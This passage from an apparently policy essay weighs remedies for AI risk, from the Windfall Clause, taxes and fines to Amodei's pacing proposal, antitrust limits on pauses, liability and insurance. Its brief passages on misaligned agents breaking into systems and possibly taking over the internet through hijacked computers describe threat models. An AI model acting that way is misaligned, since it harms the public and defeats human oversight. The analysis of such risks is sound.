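Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, takes a different approach. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales, an Oxford researcher, makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several different harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, lower wages and more concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
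3. The combined damage will be great enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe, such as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dictatorship.

Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study, and his argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeover or a superintelligent AI rebelling. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit.

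To illustrate the second claim, suppose a cyberattack on a power grid and a wave of disinformation would each do 10 units of harm alone. If both happened at once, people might ignore official instructions during the blackout, and the total harm might be 50. Preventing either one would then avoid 40 units, because only 10 would remain. A register that assigned 40 units to each would add up to 80, more than the total harm of 50. Bales mentions this double-counting problem in a footnote but doesn't solve it.

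The two dangers can combine. A company might cut its security staff to raise profits, and a misaligned agent might then break in more easily. Mass unemployment could also leave a government with less money to repair the damage.

The main objection is that Bales looks only at how things could go wrong. He sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks, and acknowledges that a full assessment would have to show that these benefits don't prevent the harms. One harm can also make another less likely. After the summer's break-ins, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, which may prevent a worse incident later. For a polycrisis to become a catastrophe, the harmful interactions would have to far outweigh protective ones like this, and nobody has yet measured either.

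## Choosing remedies and checking that they reach the cause

A tax on AI profits could make incomes more equal without making any company test its models for longer, and longer testing wouldn't replace lost wages. Each step in the commercial argument needs its own remedy, so officials should decide in advance what would have to change for a remedy to count as a success.

| Link | Remedies | Evidence of success |
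|---|---|---|
| A few owners grow very rich | Profit-sharing promises, taxes, public funds | The richest owners' share of wealth stops rising |
| Companies hurry | Common rules, agreements | Companies delay models over dangers that their customers wouldn't notice |
| AI removes practical limits | Outside access to company records | Inspectors find schemes before a victim complains |
| Outsiders bear the cost | Liability, compulsory insurance | Victims receive payment, and careless companies pay higher premiums |

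### A promise to share the winnings

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise, before anyone knows which of them will win, to donate part of any extremely large profit. The promise works like an income tax, but its brackets grow with the world economy:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
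|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion. It owes

- nothing on the first $120 billion,
- 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and
- 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion, which is $360 billion.

The total is $370.8 billion, or about 12% of the profit. A company that made $500 billion would owe only $3.8 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing for 2026 because it has barely begun to make a profit, although each of its founders already holds shares worth about $20 billion. Those shares are valuable because investors expect future profits, but the clause requires no payment until the company earns them.

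O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, while the promise looked cheap. For a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, they put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The low cost also supports their legal argument, because courts judge a donation by how it looked when the directors approved it. If the chance is now 20%, the expected cost is about $13 billion, and shareholders have more reason to object.

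OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was a similar promise, but the company dropped it in October 2025 after investors asked for ordinary shares. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies could avoid paying through contract loopholes or clever accounting. An analyst should find out who can cancel such a promise before giving a company credit for it.

### Taxes and public funds

A tax doesn't need the company's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be the better remedy, but they point out that a private promise doesn't require a political majority and that the money can go abroad, where people may also lose work. *Democratising AI* (2023) mentions the concern that taxes may not be enough if a few companies monopolise the profits.

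A tax on capital acts directly on accumulated fortunes. If an owner's fortune grows by 9% a year in an economy that grows by 5%, an annual tax of a little under 4% of the fortune would stop the owner's share of total wealth from rising. But governments find private fortunes hard to value, and owners can move, which is why Trammell and Patel wanted the tax to be global.

A tax on AI use would be easier to collect but would raise little at first. If behaviour didn't change, a 5% tax on the $177 billion that businesses spend on AI each year would raise about $9 billion, or roughly a dollar for each person in the world. Customers would pay part of the tax, and it would miss companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

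A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them a dividend. If the fund buys the shares at the market price, the previous owners receive full value and the public takes on the risk of a crash. Wealth moves to the public only if companies hand over shares for less than they are worth, for example as a tax. A government that owns part of a frontier company may also hesitate to slow it down.

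Governments have tried few of these ideas on AI itself. The European Parliament rejected a tax on robots in 2017, and South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation around the same time. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund financed by oil revenue. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, though not specifically for AI.

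These remedies would do little about the race. In the two-company game, where each company loses 50 in a disaster, a tax would have to take about 83% of the winner's prize before caution became a better choice than recklessness. The Windfall Clause would lower the loss at which caution becomes the better choice only from 287.5 to about 252, even for the company with $3 trillion of profit. These remedies also do nothing to make a misaligned system safer, except by paying for research.

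### Making recklessness unprofitable

A safety rule that applies to every company changes what each one gains by cutting corners. In the same game, each company gains an extra 19 by being reckless, so a fine just above 19 would end the race if inspectors caught every case. If they caught only one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed 190, nearly twice the prize.

Existing fines are much smaller than that. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual sales, or $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in sales. If the prize is worth $1 trillion and the game's proportions hold, the fine would have to be $190 billion even with perfect inspection.

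The AI Act also lets European officials restrict or recall a model. That is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, because it takes away the lead the company hurried to gain. But officials can use this power well only if they know what is happening inside the company.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei's September essay starts from that problem. He wanted to slow down partly because of the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as the ones in that breach, but more capable, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

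Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean a halt. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Each of his three steps depends on a condition:

- *Embedded evaluators* can check safety practices and report incidents only if a company lets them in or a government requires it.
- *Coordination among democratic countries* would cover safety standards as well as speed, and some forms of it need government support to be legal.
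- *Global coordination* with authoritarian governments works only if each side can check that the other complies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies use the time well. An evaluator could judge such a delay by recording how much staff and computing power a company moves to safety work during it, and whether serious faults then become rarer.

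Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies reacted by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI said it would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. Amodei then proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing.

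Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei's concern did not lead Anthropic to delay its share sale. Karpf is right about penalties, but evaluators could still make a later law far more effective by raising the chance of detection. In the game, raising that chance from one case in ten to nine in ten would cut the necessary fine from 190 to about 21.

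### Why competitors may not simply agree

American competition law may forbid the second step if companies take it by themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are among those few, and a pause is in form an agreement not to develop or release products.

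A safety defence could fail even if a court weighed both sides. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the law's basic policy, which is that competition produces better results.

The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model's failure in a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause:

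| Version | Legal risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small |
| Each company signs a contract with a shared auditor that triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still halts the others | Larger |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High | Largest, if they can check on each other |

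Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would keep a pause in place. A court would also look for them as proof of an illegal agreement.

On September 18, within a week of the companies' endorsements, four consumers filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a narrow waiver, and two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't intend to wait for one. The consumers cite Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

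Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao dismiss the request as a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

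Other lawyers think a narrower approach is possible. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill that would protect legitimate joint work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already cooperate more than one might think from the debate.

A broad antitrust exemption is hard to justify, because a binding law would solve the problem without one. If a statute ordered every company to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers such a statute the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. Until one passes, a narrow protection could let companies share test results and warn one another about faults, with officials present and no discussion of prices. Conduct permitted in the United States might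 still violate European law. Officials can also judge whether the companies are sincere by checking that they take the precautions that need no agreement, such as monitoring their own tests.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms, so it acts directly on the externality. It also applies to both channels, because a victim doesn't have to prove what a model was trying to do. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. He also wants regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

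If every company rushes its tests, a court that sets the standard of care by comparing a company with its rivals may find a rushed test reasonable. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would avoid that problem but might deter some useful products.

The larger difficulty is that the harm can exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm to others. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion a year. They therefore have reason to spend only up to $1 billion a year on a safeguard that eliminates the risk, even though it would be worth $10 billion a year to the public.

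Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could cover the whole loss, since the premium would then reflect the full danger. Insurers normally cope with risk by spreading it. Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $140 million. If instead all the companies use the same AI model, and a fault has a 1% chance of hitting them all at once, the average loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. It has to hold enough capital for that year or leave part of the risk uncovered.

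This is why Anthropic could warn investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Insurers also have little past data from which to calculate a premium. A law that demanded full cover for the worst cases would therefore amount to a ban, because no company could buy that cover. American nuclear law instead requires operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and it caps their total liability, which leaves any loss above the cap to victims or taxpayers.

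Some legal scholars suggest charging companies for near misses. Suppose an incident that could easily have become the $10 trillion disaster is 100 times as likely as the disaster. If courts charged $100 billion for each such incident, which the company could pay, the expected charge would be $10 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. But the charge depends on a ratio that nobody can measure well, and companies would have a strong reason to hide their near misses. Embedded evaluators or protected whistleblowers would make hiding them harder.

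For ordinary accidents, a regulator can check whether companies that take more precautions pay lower premiums. If every company pays the same premium, insurance spreads the cost without changing behaviour.

### Who can overrule a company's good intentions

Public benefit status is the weakest of the remedies that try to change how a company makes decisions. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't fix how much weight directors must give to profit and to the public purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the two, so injured outsiders can't. Shareholders can also usually vote to end the status.

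Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results, and proposes a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders. It would cover, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Outsiders could compare the statement with incidents and court records.

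A trust has more power if it can choose directors, as Anthropic's can. But when Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it described provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees may also be reluctant to use their powers against managers they depend on for information.

OpenAI's history shows that people can override nonprofit control without breaking any rule. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Almost all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep the company running without its staff. When OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, state attorneys general helped to preserve it, so nonprofit control seems to work best when a public official can enforce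 it.

If a company's directors never disagree with its executives, outsiders cannot tell whether the directors' oversight has any effect. Better evidence would be a decision that directors or trustees imposed on unwilling executives, at a real cost to shareholders, and that was still in force a year later. Depending on its subject, such a decision could reduce the danger from either concentrated wealth or commercial pressure.

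### Fewer companies or more

Most of the race models suggest that merging frontier companies would make the remaining companies more careful. But it would also leave fewer people in charge of a technology everyone else depends on. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* cites research on how market concentration turns into political power, and warns that people who gain power from AI might use it to resist redistribution. If so, a government that allowed a monopoly and planned to tax it later might no longer be able to.

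Splitting up AI companies or encouraging open-weight models gives customers alternatives, so no single supplier can cut off a country. But more companies may then compete to be first, and people can keep running an open model even if it has a dangerous fault.

Public ownership doesn't remove the conflict either. DIW Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist zu gefährlich für ein paar Superreiche* argues that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies. A single state developer would have no commercial rival, but the government would control both the soldiers and the best AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes letting a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments decide the pace. That would spread control over the pace, though somebody would still have to enforce the assembly's decisions.

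The conflict is sharpest for remedies that change the number of companies. Remedies that change what a company gains from recklessness, or who receives the profit, mostly escape it:

| Remedy | Racing | Concentrated power | Danger from autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge frontier companies | Less | More | Lower, if the merged company uses the time for safety |
| Release the best models openly | Probably more | Less | Higher, because nobody can recall them |
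| Tax large fortunes | Little change | Less | Little change |
| Enforce a common safety rule | Less | A little more, if only rich companies can afford to comply | Lower, if the rule covers misalignment |
| Impose liability that companies can pay | Less | Little change | Lower for small accidents |

Combining remedies can do more than any single one. Governments could apply strict rules only to the most capable models and leave the rest open to competition and open release. Small companies could then compete for most customers, since open models trail the best closed ones by only months. The capability cutoff would need regular review, because next year's open models may be as capable as today's restricted ones. Taxes on capital could limit the fortunes of those who remain at the frontier.

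### The case against intervening

Delaying AI can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. Suppose faster AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If the worst realistic disaster would kill a million people, the delay would have to reduce the chance of that disaster from 100% to zero just to save as many lives as it lost. The case for slowing down is therefore much stronger for someone who takes extinction seriously than for someone who worries only about smaller accidents. A one-week precaution also needs much less evidence to justify it than a one-year pause.

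Rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.02% of revenue from a company with $100 billion in sales, but 20% from a company with $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers, and that Amodei's plan would crush them. Exempting models below a high level of capability would answer much of this objection. But the exemption would not help a small company that reaches the frontier, and the largest companies would still have the most lobbyists trying to influence where officials set the level.

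The newspaper separately criticizes export controls, which Amodei wants to keep. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, Beijing invested billions in its own chip industry, which became a fiercer competitor. China might have done this anyway, but the example suggests that a rival can adapt to a restriction.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. This has little downside if the danger turns out to be modest, but it could fail if AI advances faster than legislators can act. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) describes political institutions as very slow. To guard against delay, a legislature could pass the rules now and let them take effect only when independent tests find a specified dangerous capability. Companies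 would then know the rules in advance, and officials wouldn't have to write them during an emergency.
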